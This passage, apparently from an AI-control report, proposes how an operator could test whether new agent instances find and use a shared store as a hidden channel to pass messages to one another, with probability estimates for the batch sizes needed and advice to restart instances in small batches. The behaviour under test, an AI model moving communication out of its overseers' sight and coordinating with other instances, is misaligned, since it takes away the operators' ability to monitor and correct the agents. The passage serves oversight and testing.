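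An operator could test this by giving new instances an empty store and some impossible tasks, then watching whether one leaves a message that another reads. The test should last well beyond the 19 hours that agents took in July, and it should include enough instances. If each instance independently has a 6% chance of looking for a hidden channel, there is a 29% chance that none of 20 instances will look for one, but only about a 0.2% chance with 100 instances. A real restart may involve thousands of instances, so the operator should also start them in small batches and check what each batch leaves in the store before starting the next.
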